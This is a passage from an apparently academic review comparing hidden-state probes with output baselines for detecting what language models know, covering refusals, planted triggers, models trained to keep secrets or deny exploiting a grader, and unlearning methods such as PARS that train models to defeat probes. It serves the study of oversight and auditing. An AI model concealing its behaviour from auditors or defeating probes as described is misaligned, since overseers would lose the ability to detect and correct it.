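In the tests so far, the models judged an answer they were given. Many probing studies instead ask a model to write an answer and then train a probe to predict whether it is correct, but the text itself can reveal this. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions of the same logic problems and compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete.

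When answers were labelled correct by counting keywords, the visible features had an AUC of 0.870 on new structures and the probe 0.856. Relabelling the answers with the verdicts of two stronger language models reduced the share labelled correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. For the 4B model, the visible features now scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which a reader can spot without knowing any logic. Even before the model wrote anything, four measures of a problem's difficulty, including the number of premises, predicted success better than any probe.

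When the text predicts correctness just as well as a probe does, a high probe score can't prove that the hidden states contain anything more, though they may. This objection applies less to the study by Gekhman and colleagues, who tested classifiers on the words of their questions and answers and found that they did no better than chance.

### A weak baseline for multiple-choice questions

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported a large advantage for hidden states on multiple-choice questions. They took 50 questions with known answers, gave the model each question together with one candidate answer, and recorded the state at the last token. From these states they computed a direction:

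direction = average of (state with right answer − mean state with wrong answers)

For each new question, the method picked the candidate answer whose state lay furthest along this direction. The best layers were 56% to 70% of the way up in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so these results come from around the top of the middle third. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the method was right 66.5% of the time in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 44.4% for the output baseline. Across the five models, its advantage on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, a collection of exam questions, reached 32 percentage points.

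The baseline was cloze scoring, which measures the probability that the model would write each candidate answer after the question. This puts the output at a disadvantage because a right answer can have a low probability if its wording is unusual. The prompt also doesn't list the candidates together, as a multiple-choice exam does, where a student only has to name the letter of the right answer.

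Armstrong and colleagues mainly compare their method with cloze scoring, so part of the method's lead may come from a question format that makes the model's output look poor. A stricter test would label the options with letters and compare the method with the model's probabilities for those letters.

The lead was largest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, at 38 to 52 points. Part of it may come from the labelled examples, which can teach a probe what kind of answer counts as true on the test. In two of the three models compared, the direction for TruthfulQA was almost perpendicular to those for ARC-Challenge and MMLU, and a direction learned on ARC-Challenge did not work on TruthfulQA. These results are hard to reconcile with a single internal representation of truth that the output does not reflect.

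### Confidence as a baseline

When there are no options to compare, researchers can use the model's confidence as the output baseline. A common measure is entropy, which is low if most of the probability is on a few tokens and high if it is spread over many. In several recent tests, probes hardly improved on such measures.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, gave Qwen2.5-7B physics problems that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory. They wanted to predict when this detail would lower the model's probability for the right answer. A probe at layer 18 of 28 had an AUC of 0.760. A classifier trained on the same labels but using only output entropy had an AUC of 0.727, and the difference was not statistically significant. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compares probes with confidence measures for predicting whether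 a model's code is correct. For DiffuCoder-7B, the probe scored 0.842 and entropy scored 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe scored 0.677, below the 0.703 scored by the code's probability. The depth at which probes did best varied between models.

Carmichael (2026) made the most detailed attempt to separate a probe's signal from the model's confidence, in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*. The probes predicted a model's loss on each token of a text, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Carmichael measured how well a probe's ranking of tokens matched the ranking by loss, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Carmichael then removed the part of both rankings that the model's highest output probability and the length of its hidden state could explain.

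In the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers), the first two controls reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Removing the effect of entropy as well reduced it to 0.211. Across 14 models, the first two controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, with a range of 44% to 76%. So more than half of what these probes found was also available from simple properties, mainly confidence.

Carmichael also trained a small neural network to predict the loss from the last layer's state. This is a stricter control than the output probabilities, since the last state can contain information that the readout ignores. With this control, a correlation of 0.140 remained at layer 8 of GPT-2, so the network did not recover some of the information in the middle of the model from the last layer. The correlation that remains after the controls for confidence also differs between models of the same depth and width.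 It was 0.313 at layer 22 of 32 in Mistral-7B, but no more than about 0.1 at any layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

A high loss doesn't always indicate a factual error, because the next word can be unpredictable even if the model has learned every fact in the text. But the probes were also of some use on questions. When Carmichael used them to flag 20% of a model's answers, they caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a check of output confidence missed.

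The choice of tokens also affects what the output shows. In the image experiments by Fedzechkina and colleagues, adding variants such as "NO" to the final logits for "Yes" and "No" raised the accuracy for the type of image noise from 0.51 to 0.83 in Llama-3.2-11B. The margin between two tokens therefore gives only a lower limit on the information in the output probabilities, even for a yes/no question.

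### Right answers just below the top

For open questions, the right answer may be among the most probable tokens without being the first. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, measured how often this happens in nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used no probe, only the final logits. Asked for the capital of Washington state, for example, a model may write "Seattle" but also give "Olympia" a high probability. Their measure is

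Hits@k = questions with a match among the k most probable tokens / all questions

For Llama-3-8B on questions drawn from Wikipedia data, they report 17.2% for k = 1 and 57.9% for k = 5. Their detailed results for k = 5 are lower, at 48.3% for the most popular entities and 36.9% for the least popular. These rise to 90.5% and 87.1% for k = 100.

These figures greatly overstate what the model knows. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive letters with the right answer, so "land" would count for Iceland, Finland and Poland. Among a hundred tokens, some will match by accident, and Tao and colleagues don't report how many matches to expect by chance. The figures also differ little between popular and obscure entities, even though the model's actual accuracy fell by almost half, from 9.8% to 5.1%, which again suggests accidental matches. On questions about books, Llama-3-8B scored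 67.8% and the much larger Llama-3-70B only 44.2%.

A second experiment by Tao and colleagues is more convincing because it requires a correct answer. The prompt told models to say "unsure" if they didn't know the answer, and they often did so. The researchers then removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens from the candidates, added the most probable remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue. For popular entities, this raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 11.2% to 23.0%, but Mistral-7B's only from 16.5% to 16.7%. Llama-3-70B had therefore said "unsure" to many questions whose right answers could be recovered from its output probabilities. Forcing a model to answer will also produce errors where it should have abstained.

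### What the disagreements consist of

Probes can be more accurate on average than a model's output probabilities because of very different kinds of disagreement between the two. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined these kinds separately in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They trained linear probes on the last layer's state at the last token of a question and its proposed answer. For comparison, they took the more probable of two answers from the model's output. They used yes/no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ), and true and false claims (CREAK).

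| Dataset | Model | Output | Probe | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | No gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | No gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between probe and output by how confident each was. They call a disagreement "confabulation" when the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure, "heterogeneity" when the probe and the output each do better on different questions, and "deception" when the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong. They stress that "deception" doesn't imply any intention on the model's part. If models routinely suppressed knowledge, this last type should be common.

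It was rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the probe or the model was uncertain in most disagreements. On BoolQ, the output was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse. The combination in the table, a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities, beat the probe in four of six cases, so the output must contain information that the probe misses.

Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and it also had many in which the probe was wrong. It was also the dataset on which the output was right only about half the time, as can happen when a model's threshold is badly placed. Liu and colleagues compared accuracies, not rankings, so an offset like the one in Qwen3-0.6B could have produced much of the gap between probe and output. They thought a better prompt would probably change the results, especially on this dataset.

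Liu and colleagues attribute the probes' success largely to better calibration, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The probes had an advantage here because they had learned from many labelled examples of the same task, while the models had seen none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on the labelled examples, its output beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on BoolQ. In a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper said that the trained model also beat a probe fitted without labels, in experiments that the paper leaves out.

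### Gaps that no single threshold explains

A misplaced threshold cannot explain every reported gap. Suppose the six margins from the first example are scores for six answers to the same question, three right and three wrong. Subtracting 3.5 from each gives 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 for the right answers and 1, −0.5 and −1.5 for the wrong ones. Eight of the nine right-wrong pairs are in the correct order both before and after the subtraction. Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by this kind of ranking within a question, so a misplaced threshold could not have produced their gaps of 14% to 57% between the probe and the best output score.

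Offsets that differ from question to question don't affect their measure either, but an offset that depends on the answer can, because it can change the ranking within a question. For example, if a model favors common names whatever the question, a common wrong answer can rank above a rare right one.

One remaining explanation is that the readout uses the wrong direction. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, one to predict the right option and one to predict the option the model would choose. The two probes' directions were 60 to 80 degrees apart on average in the middle layers. In later layers, the angle approached 90 degrees, which is about the angle between random directions.

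This fits the idea that the upper layers prepare an answer along directions that no longer match the ones for knowledge. However, angles between trained probes are hard to interpret, because probes with quite different weights can make similar predictions when the numbers in a state are correlated. Villuri and colleagues compared the directions by how well they separated valid from invalid conclusions. In Qwen3-0.6B, the readout separated them 75% as well as the best probe direction did, and in the 4B model it separated them equally well. A misaligned readout is therefore a plausible cause of some gaps, but not a general property of these models.

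The gaps that Park and colleagues found also vary greatly between tests. They compared the probe's answers with the options the model chose. The probe was about 20 percentage points more accurate on TruthfulQA in both models, but at most 0.2 points more accurate on ARC-Challenge. The gain on ARC-Challenge may have been so much smaller than the one Armstrong and colleagues found against cloze scoring because the models saw the options in the prompt. The layers shown for Qwen2.5-7B were layer 19 of 28 for TruthfulQA and layer 24 for ARC-Challenge. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the correct answer to about half the questions is "undetermined", but Llama chose it only 13% to 27% of the time. Its probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time and were 11 to 29 points more accurate. Raising the score of "undetermined" by a constant might have closed part of that gap without using hidden states.

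Perhaps Gekhman and colleagues found larger gaps because their questions were harder. The models' top answers were right only about 21% of the time, whereas Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, which leaves a probe little to improve. The short mazes, which Qwen3-0.6B could only partly solve, also gave a larger gap than the logic questions. But difficulty alone isn't enough to produce a large gap, since Llama was right only 54.7% of the time on the science and engineering questions in MMLU and the probe gained 0.2 points. Those questions come with options, whereas Gekhman and colleagues asked for rare facts that a model has to recall. Their truth score reduces this difference, because the model sees a proposed answer and only has to judge it, yet the probe still did better than that score.

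Gekhman and colleagues also gave the probe an advantage by training it on 2,000 labelled questions, while the output scores had no training. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much additional information can improve a baseline. It predicts the correctness of answers from Ouro, a model that passes its states through the same layers several times. Adding hidden states to output probabilities raised the AUC by 0.153. When the baseline also included features of the question, the gain fell to 0.053 and was no longer clearly above zero. Adding these features would not reduce the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because features of a question can't affect a ranking of answers to that question.

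Labelled data could still improve the output baseline if it were used to learn how to combine several scores. Suppose the right answer scores 0.6 on both the truth score and the length-normalised probability, one wrong answer scores 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores 0.1 and 0.9. Each score ranks the right answer above only one of the wrong ones. The sum of the two scores is 1.2 for the right answer and 1.0 for each wrong one, so it ranks the right answer above both.

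The training data seems the most likely source of at least part of the gap, given Liu and colleagues' results from training the model on the same labels as the probe. It is also the easiest explanation to test. Researchers could fit a combination of output scores on the 2,000 labelled questions and show the model all the candidate answers together, each with its own letter. If the probe still ranked answers better, neither a misplaced threshold nor the extra labels could explain its lead.

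## Information withheld by instruction or training

When a probe ranks answers to questions about rare facts better than the model's output does, researchers can rarely tell why the model didn't output the right answer, or whether it ever learned the fact. Deliberate suppression removes much of this uncertainty. Researchers who tell a model not to mention white bears, or train it to hide the word "gold", know what the model is withholding and why. They can also compare the model with and without the instruction, or before and after the training.

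These tests have their own weaknesses. An instruction has to name or describe what it forbids, so a probe may detect only the words of the prompt. Training can create a much stronger signal than a model would develop by itself.

### Forbidden concepts

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested instructions to mention or avoid a concept on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The title refers to a finding from psychology that people who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more. They added either "Do not mention white bear" or a request to include one to prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment". The experiment covered 17 concepts and 136 such prompts.

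For each concept and layer, they trained a linear probe to distinguish text that expresses the concept from similar text that doesn't. They then applied the probes to the prompts and measured

suppression difference = probe's p with the prohibition − probe's p without the concept

Probes that read only the last token had a mean AUC of 0.86 across layers and concepts. This measures how well the probes recognize a concept in held-out examples, not how much of it remains after a prohibition. The average p at layer 3 was 0.39 without the prohibition and 0.67 with it, the largest difference at any layer. The difference peaked in layers 1 to 4 and then shrank with depth. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model represents the concept while it processes the instruction, and that later layers weaken that representation as the model prepares a compliant answer.

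Word order could also explain the early peak. In the sample prompts, the prohibition ends with the concept's name, while the request to include the concept ends with "in the description". At layer 3, the probe gave these requests a p of only 0.37, slightly less than for prompts that don't mention the concept. The last token may therefore simply pick up the word just before it.

The fading at the last token doesn't mean that the upper layers lose the concept. When the probes read the tokens associated with the concept, p stayed high all the way up:

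| Layer | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

However, the suppression difference is almost the same after the last layer (0.59) as at the input (0.58), where the state contains little more than the word itself. The upper layers evidently preserve the forbidden word at its own position, as expected when layers add to a running sum. This is only weak evidence that the model is still processing the concept when it writes.

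Prompts that describe the concept without naming it are a stricter test. Ramnauth and Scassellati told the model not to allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", and averaged the states over all token positions. The suppression difference was 0.44 in the lower third of the layers, 0.34 in the middle third and 0.47 in the upper third. The difference also dipped in the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and was 0.38 and 0.42 in their upper layers. The description nearly defines the concept, so the prompt still supplies much of the information, but in this test the information clearly does not disappear in the upper layers.

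For probes of the upper layers, the choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. A probe at the last token can miss information that the same layer still holds at earlier tokens. A probe at the forbidden word will find that information whether or not it affects the model's answer.

### What the text gives away

A model can obey an instruction not to use a word and still include related ideas in its answer. Ramnauth and Scassellati measured how similar in meaning the model's texts were to a forbidden concept. The average similarity was 0.273 without the prohibition and 0.285 with it, and they interpret the increase as leakage. But the similarity was 0.297 when they prohibited an unrelated concept, so the small increase may have little to do with the original concept.

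Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found much clearer leakage in larger models. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to reveal or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. They then gave a second copy of the model two stories written with different secrets and asked it to pick the one that went with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Although the secret word never appeared in a story, the reader was right about it 79.3% of the time for Llama 4 Maverick and 78.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. When its word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Short jokes revealed nothing about the word, mainly because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever it was.

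When the models were told more strictly to avoid all related themes, the reader often chose the wrong story. Its accuracy fell to 25.0% for Opus and 8.8% for GPT-5.4. Accuracy this far below chance still reveals the secret, because reversing the reader's choices would identify the right GPT-5.4 story 91% of the time. Only DeepSeek V3.2's stories came close to hiding the secret in this test, with accuracy of 47.5%, near the 50% expected from guessing.

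The output baseline for withheld information therefore has to include what a careful reader can infer from the text, as well as the probability of the secret word. This matters most for large models. Holtzman and West found no detectable leakage in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the reader was right 84% of the time for the model with 70 billion.

### Answers that a model refuses to give

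A refusal contains less information than a story, so a probe can add more. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked chat models (Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Yi-6B) for numbers such as the average IQ of people in an occupation or the share who regularly lie at work. The questions covered 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. On average, the models refused 63% of the time.

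The labels for the probes were numbers that the models output under prompts to which they do respond, not true values. Many of the quantities are poorly defined or impossible to measure reliably, and Shrivastava and Holtzman do not endorse any value for them. A successful probe shows that a hidden state predicts the number the model would output, which may only reflect a prejudice in its training data.

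They took the hidden states from the prompt "This document describes" followed by the name of a country, occupation or person. The prompt did not mention IQ or crime rates. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token and tested it on names not in the training set.

For Gemma-2-9B, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's statements was around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. A correlation of 0.7 means that the predictions account for about half of the variation in the stated numbers, and a correlation of 0.9 means about 81%. Correlations were significantly lower for the two smaller models, though many were still around 0.6. For the average IQ of a country, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in all three models.

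Shrivastava and Holtzman report these results for the best layer, but its depth varied and they do not identify it. The results are therefore weak evidence about the upper layers. Some of them also concern information that the model did not refuse to give. Gemma-2-9B always refused to estimate how many people in an occupation were dishonest, but never refused to estimate their income.

Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base versions of the models, which have not learned to refuse, and applied the probes unchanged to the states of the chat versions. For many attributes, these probes predicted the chat model's statements about as well as probes trained on the chat model itself. The later training evidently left the relevant directions largely in place, even where it taught the model to refuse.

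To test whether the same information is connected with other behavior, they had the models compare up to 15,000 random pairs per attribute, such as two occupations, again under prompts to which the models respond. They turned the choices into a score for each item with the Bradley-Terry model, in which

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, for example, the model should choose A about 73% of the time. In Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between these scores and the probe's predictions was above 0.7 for both the IQ of an occupation and its share of women. Shrivastava and Holtzman take this as a sign that the model uses the information. But the comparisons and the numerical statements could both depend on the same associations without the model using the direction the probe found, and only an intervention could show whether the model uses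 it.

The probes did much worse for political leaders and invented people, and probes from the base models transferred poorly to these groups. There is no fact to recall about an invented person, so the number probably depends largely on how the question is asked. Probes on the states from one of the two types of prompt that drew out answers also beat probes on the neutral sentence by more than 0.1 in nearly every case, so some of the answer may form only when the model processes the question.

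A probe could also estimate an occupation's IQ score from related information, such as its usual level of education. This objection applies less to a calculation with one right answer. In *An experiment on hidden cognition*, Järviniemi (2024) mentions asking a model for the median of seven numbers, with and without telling it that the answer would help a harmful plan. The model refused when told about the plan, but probes found the right answer about equally well in both cases. This suggests that the model completed the calculation before refusing, but doesn't establish it, because Järviniemi gives no figures for the test.

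### Errors taught for a marked context

Researchers can train a model further to replace a truth they choose with a false answer they choose. Mallen and colleagues did this with their models that err only when the prompt names Bob. Last-layer probes could still find the truth on those prompts, but the probes had learned from correct labels for prompts naming Bob. Someone auditing an untrustworthy model would not have such labels, and might be able to check only its easier answers.

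They therefore trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. To express the result, they calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers a probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from last-layer probes that predict Bob's erroneous answers, and the ceiling from last-layer probes that predict the truth on Alice's prompts. On hard questions, their average AUCs were 0.53 and 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. Without the change in difficulty, it closed 89% of the gap.

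This method used contrast pairs, which are two copies of a prompt, one with "True" added and the other with "False" (or an equivalent pair of answers). The probe read the model's states at both answers together, after the model had processed them.

These figures come from the earliest layer whose AUC on familiar examples was at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. If the best layer scored 0.90, for example, the rule would pick the first layer to reach 0.88. The rule favors earlier layers because later-layer probes sometimes reproduced Bob's errors, so the 75% and 89% are weak evidence about the upper layers.

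The choice of probe also mattered when the prompt wording varied. With ten or more prompt templates for Mistral-7B, the share recovered by the contrast-pair method fell only from 87% to 83%. The share recovered by contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, fell from 67% to about zero. Adding a standard closing question to each template raised that share to 52%. A probe may therefore fail because of the prompt format rather than because the model lacks the knowledge.

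Mallen and colleagues also tested whether they could detect a model giving Bob's kind of answer without any examples of it. They combined the scores of probes from all layers, recorded the usual pattern on Alice's easy questions, and measured how far each new case departed from it. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95. They were probably responding to more than the name Bob in the prompt, because they did worse on tasks where the models had not learned Bob's errors well.

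### A trigger whose response has been trained away

In the Alice and Bob experiment, the model still gives the false answers. Järviniemi's main experiment tested what remains after further training has removed a planted behavior. It used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and prompts that listed a user's gender, age, employment and other details, followed by a request for a short explanation of a topic.

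Järviniemi trained the model to include "surprise" or a related word in its explanation when these details met the conditions of a decision tree, and to write normally otherwise. For example, an employed man met the conditions only if he had a doctorate, and an unemployed man only if he was married.

A linear probe can't easily compute such a rule from the separate details, because the relevance of each detail depends on the others. But it can do better than chance, because women were more likely than men to meet the conditions. From the probabilities Järviniemi gives, guessing from gender alone would be right about 65% of the time, so the untrained model is an important baseline.

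| Stage | Best layer | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24 | 74% |
| After learning the response | 13 | 100% |
| Soon after losing the response | 16 | about 90% |
| After much longer training | 13 | about 85% |

The second round of training used only normal explanations. About 200 examples removed the word almost completely, but a probe could still detect the trigger much better than before the experiment. Even after 10,000 examples, the probe retained about 42% of its improvement over the untrained model, since (85 − 74)/(100 − 74) = 0.42.

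The model's behavior had therefore returned to normal much faster than its hidden states. But after the response disappeared, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output, so the peak overstates how much information reached the top layers. The 90% is also hard to interpret. The model might still compute the whole rule, but less reliably, or it might compute only some branches of it. Järviniemi could not tell which from probes on individual details, and called the experiment quite uninformative. Invented attributes with no meaning outside the experiment would have given a cleaner baseline.

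### Models that keep a secret

A secret word is easier to interpret than a decision tree because the logit lens can show the word itself. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version gave hints about one secret word but never stated it, even if the user guessed it. The word did not appear in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

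The researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32 of 42, in the upper third. They averaged each token's probability over the whole response, removed the tokens the model wrote, and took the remaining tokens with the highest averages as guesses. They compared this with a second model, Gemma 3 12B, which tried to guess the word from the hints alone.

| Reader | Models whose word it found in at least one of ten responses | Accuracy over all responses |
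|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35.0% |
| Model reading the hints, one guess | 95% | 54.5% |

The secret word was visible in the upper layers of many models, but the models' output was a better source. The researchers point out that the output might lose this advantage if a model were hiding a complex objective instead of giving hints about a word.

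A second study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two other kinds of secret. One version of Gemma 2 9B gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender. A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction that it had learned not to disclose. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret from a response alone or from a response and a readout from a middle layer.

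On ordinary prompts, the readouts usually improved the auditor's guesses. The same readouts taken from the models before the secret training did not help, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original Llama could already partly decode. It is therefore unlikely that the auditor was only reading general associations with the prompt.

When the prompts asked for the secret directly, the readouts helped less, and hardly at all with the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without retrieving the secret, because the refusal doesn't depend on it. The knowledge may then be stored in the weights but absent from the hidden states of that response. A failed probe on a refusal is therefore poor evidence that training has removed the knowledge. Some techniques that used only the model's text did much better, finding the gender and the encoded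 instruction over 90% of the time.

The training data can also make a secret unnaturally easy to read. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models only on conversations related to the secret. This biased the models' states towards the secret in general and made internal readouts look too effective, especially for the secret word. They later added ten times as many unrelated examples. The 20 models in the first study were also trained without unrelated examples, so their logit-lens results may be too high as well.

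### Concealed behavior and censorship

Later studies test more complicated secrets. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned odd habits to please a fictional grader, such as inserting irrelevant population figures. Further training had taught it never to disclose this. Dietz and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights that made the model review its own behavior when they were switched on after a response. In the table, overall accuracy is the average of the previous two columns.

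| Reviewer | Exploiting responses flagged | Clean responses passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing model | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Original Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Best trained reviewer | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The original Llama had no special knowledge of the fictional habits but still flagged nearly half of the exploiting responses, so it is a fairer baseline than the concealing model, which always denied them. The reviewer's 24-point lead over the original Llama probably reflects knowledge from the concealing model's training, since some of the reviewer's outputs named the fictional habits. But the reviewer, unlike the original Llama, had also learned from labelled reviews.

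The best reviewer, which was 96.0% accurate, reprocessed the whole conversation with the additional weights switched on, so it did not read the hidden states that had produced the response. When Dietz and colleagues left those states unchanged and switched on the weights only for the review, accuracy was 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data. The 96.0% is therefore better evidence of knowledge in the model's weights than of information in its original hidden states.

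A direct comparison with linear probes used Qwen3-14B and a wider range of misconduct. The best probe averaged the states at layer 20 of 40 over the response. It classified 88.2% of responses correctly, compared with 93.9% for the trained reviewer. On types of misconduct absent from the training data, accuracy fell to 81.0% for the probe and 90.6% for the reviewer.

All of these secrets were planted for research. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which their developer trained to censor politically sensitive topics. The researchers wrote questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. The models often made false claims but sometimes gave correct answers, which suggests they had learned the facts.

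The researchers then tried to detect false responses. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did about as well as asking the censored model to judge its own response, and both came close to the performance of an uncensored model. The probes took less compute to run, but their accuracy does not show knowledge that the model could not express in its output, because the model also gave the judgment when asked in the right way.

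### What probes find after unlearning

Instructions and secrecy training are meant to keep information out of a model's answers. Unlearning is further training meant to remove the information from the model, for example because it is private or dangerous. Most unlearning methods lower the probability of the unwanted text while trying to preserve other abilities. Researchers often judge success by what the model writes, but this can't show whether the information was removed or only suppressed.

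*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why some information in a model's last hidden state can't affect its output. Suppose a model has three possible next tokens with logits of 5, 3 and 1. If moving the last hidden state in some direction adds 2 to every logit, they become 7, 5 and 3. The probabilities remain 87%, 12% and 2%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Information stored along that direction therefore has no effect on the next token, however strong it is.

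In practice, a direction may change the differences slightly. Let ε measure how far its effects on the logits are from being the same for every token, and let S be the sensitive information. If the signal for S along this direction has variance σ² and unrelated noise has variance τ², both normally distributed, their theorem gives

information about S in the last state ≥ ½ log(1 + σ²/τ²)

information about S in the next token ≤ ε²σ²

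With σ = 3, τ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the state contains at least 1.66 bits about S, while the next token adds at most 0.13 bits to what the prompt already reveals. The theorem proves that such a gap is possible, but not that actual unlearning methods create one, since they can change every layer and not just the readout.

To look for a gap, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate readout for each layer of the unlearned models. They started each one as a copy of the model's own readout, trained it on some of the questions the model was supposed to forget, and then used it to generate answers to others. They call it a generative probe because it generates text. The probe is linear but has a very large number of weights.

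One question was what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a party for Elton John and David Furnish. The right answer is 2005. After three different unlearning methods, Llama 2 7B answered 2004, 2001 or 2000, but the probe at layer 28 produced 2005 each time. The paper numbers the final layer 31, so this is a rare example of a reading from the upper layers. The paper reports substantial leakage in hidden states on three standard tests, covering invented authors, news and books, and hazardous knowledge.

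Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) had looked like the most successful method under earlier probes. It pushes the hidden states for unwanted text away from their usual values at chosen layers, rather than only changing the model's answers. In the original evaluation, linear probes recovered little of the knowledge afterwards, but they only had to choose among a few answers to a multiple-choice question. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a generative probe on intermediate layers of a model treated with RMU and found severe leakage.

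These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two probes have different targets and read different tokens. The generative probe can also learn about a topic from its training questions, particularly if they overlap with the test questions. To know how much of its score reflects what the model retained, we would have to compare it with the same probe's score on a model that was never trained on the unwanted text.

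Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a small amount of further training on part of the unwanted material brought back much of the supposedly forgotten information. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) cites similar findings from several research groups, including recovery after training on unrelated tasks. Unrelated training can't teach the missing facts, so recovery in those cases suggests that the weights still contained them, but it doesn't show that a probe could have read them from the hidden states before that training.

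Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression), which targets hidden states directly. During unlearning, probes at several layers learn to extract the unwanted information while the model learns to make them fail. After this training, the model answered the question about the party with 2012, and the probe produced an irrelevant phrase about Silicon Valley. On questions about the invented authors, none of the model's answers still implied the correct answer.

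Further training can still restore information suppressed by PARS. After training on some of the unwanted news articles, a model treated with PARS reproduced 61% less of their wording than one treated with SAM, an earlier method designed to resist such training, but scored only 19% lower on knowledge of their content. PARS also trains the model against particular probes at particular layers, so a different method of reading the model's layers might still succeed where those probes fail.

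## When a probe finds something other than the model's knowledge

The very large probes that Reisizadeh and colleagues used on unlearned models may have succeeded partly because of the questions they were trained on. Smaller probes can mislead in other ways, such as by detecting that a question is easy, that a sentence sounds familiar, or that someone in the prompt holds an opinion. Researchers have developed controls for these shortcuts, but each control rules out only the shortcut it imitates.

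### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful probe has found something in the model or just learned the task. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word in English sentences from the states of ELMo, a two-layer language model from 2018.

For comparison, they drew one of 45 parts of speech at random for every word in the vocabulary and made it that word's label in every sentence. "Run" might count as an adjective wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and use it to calculate a probe's selectivity:

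selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
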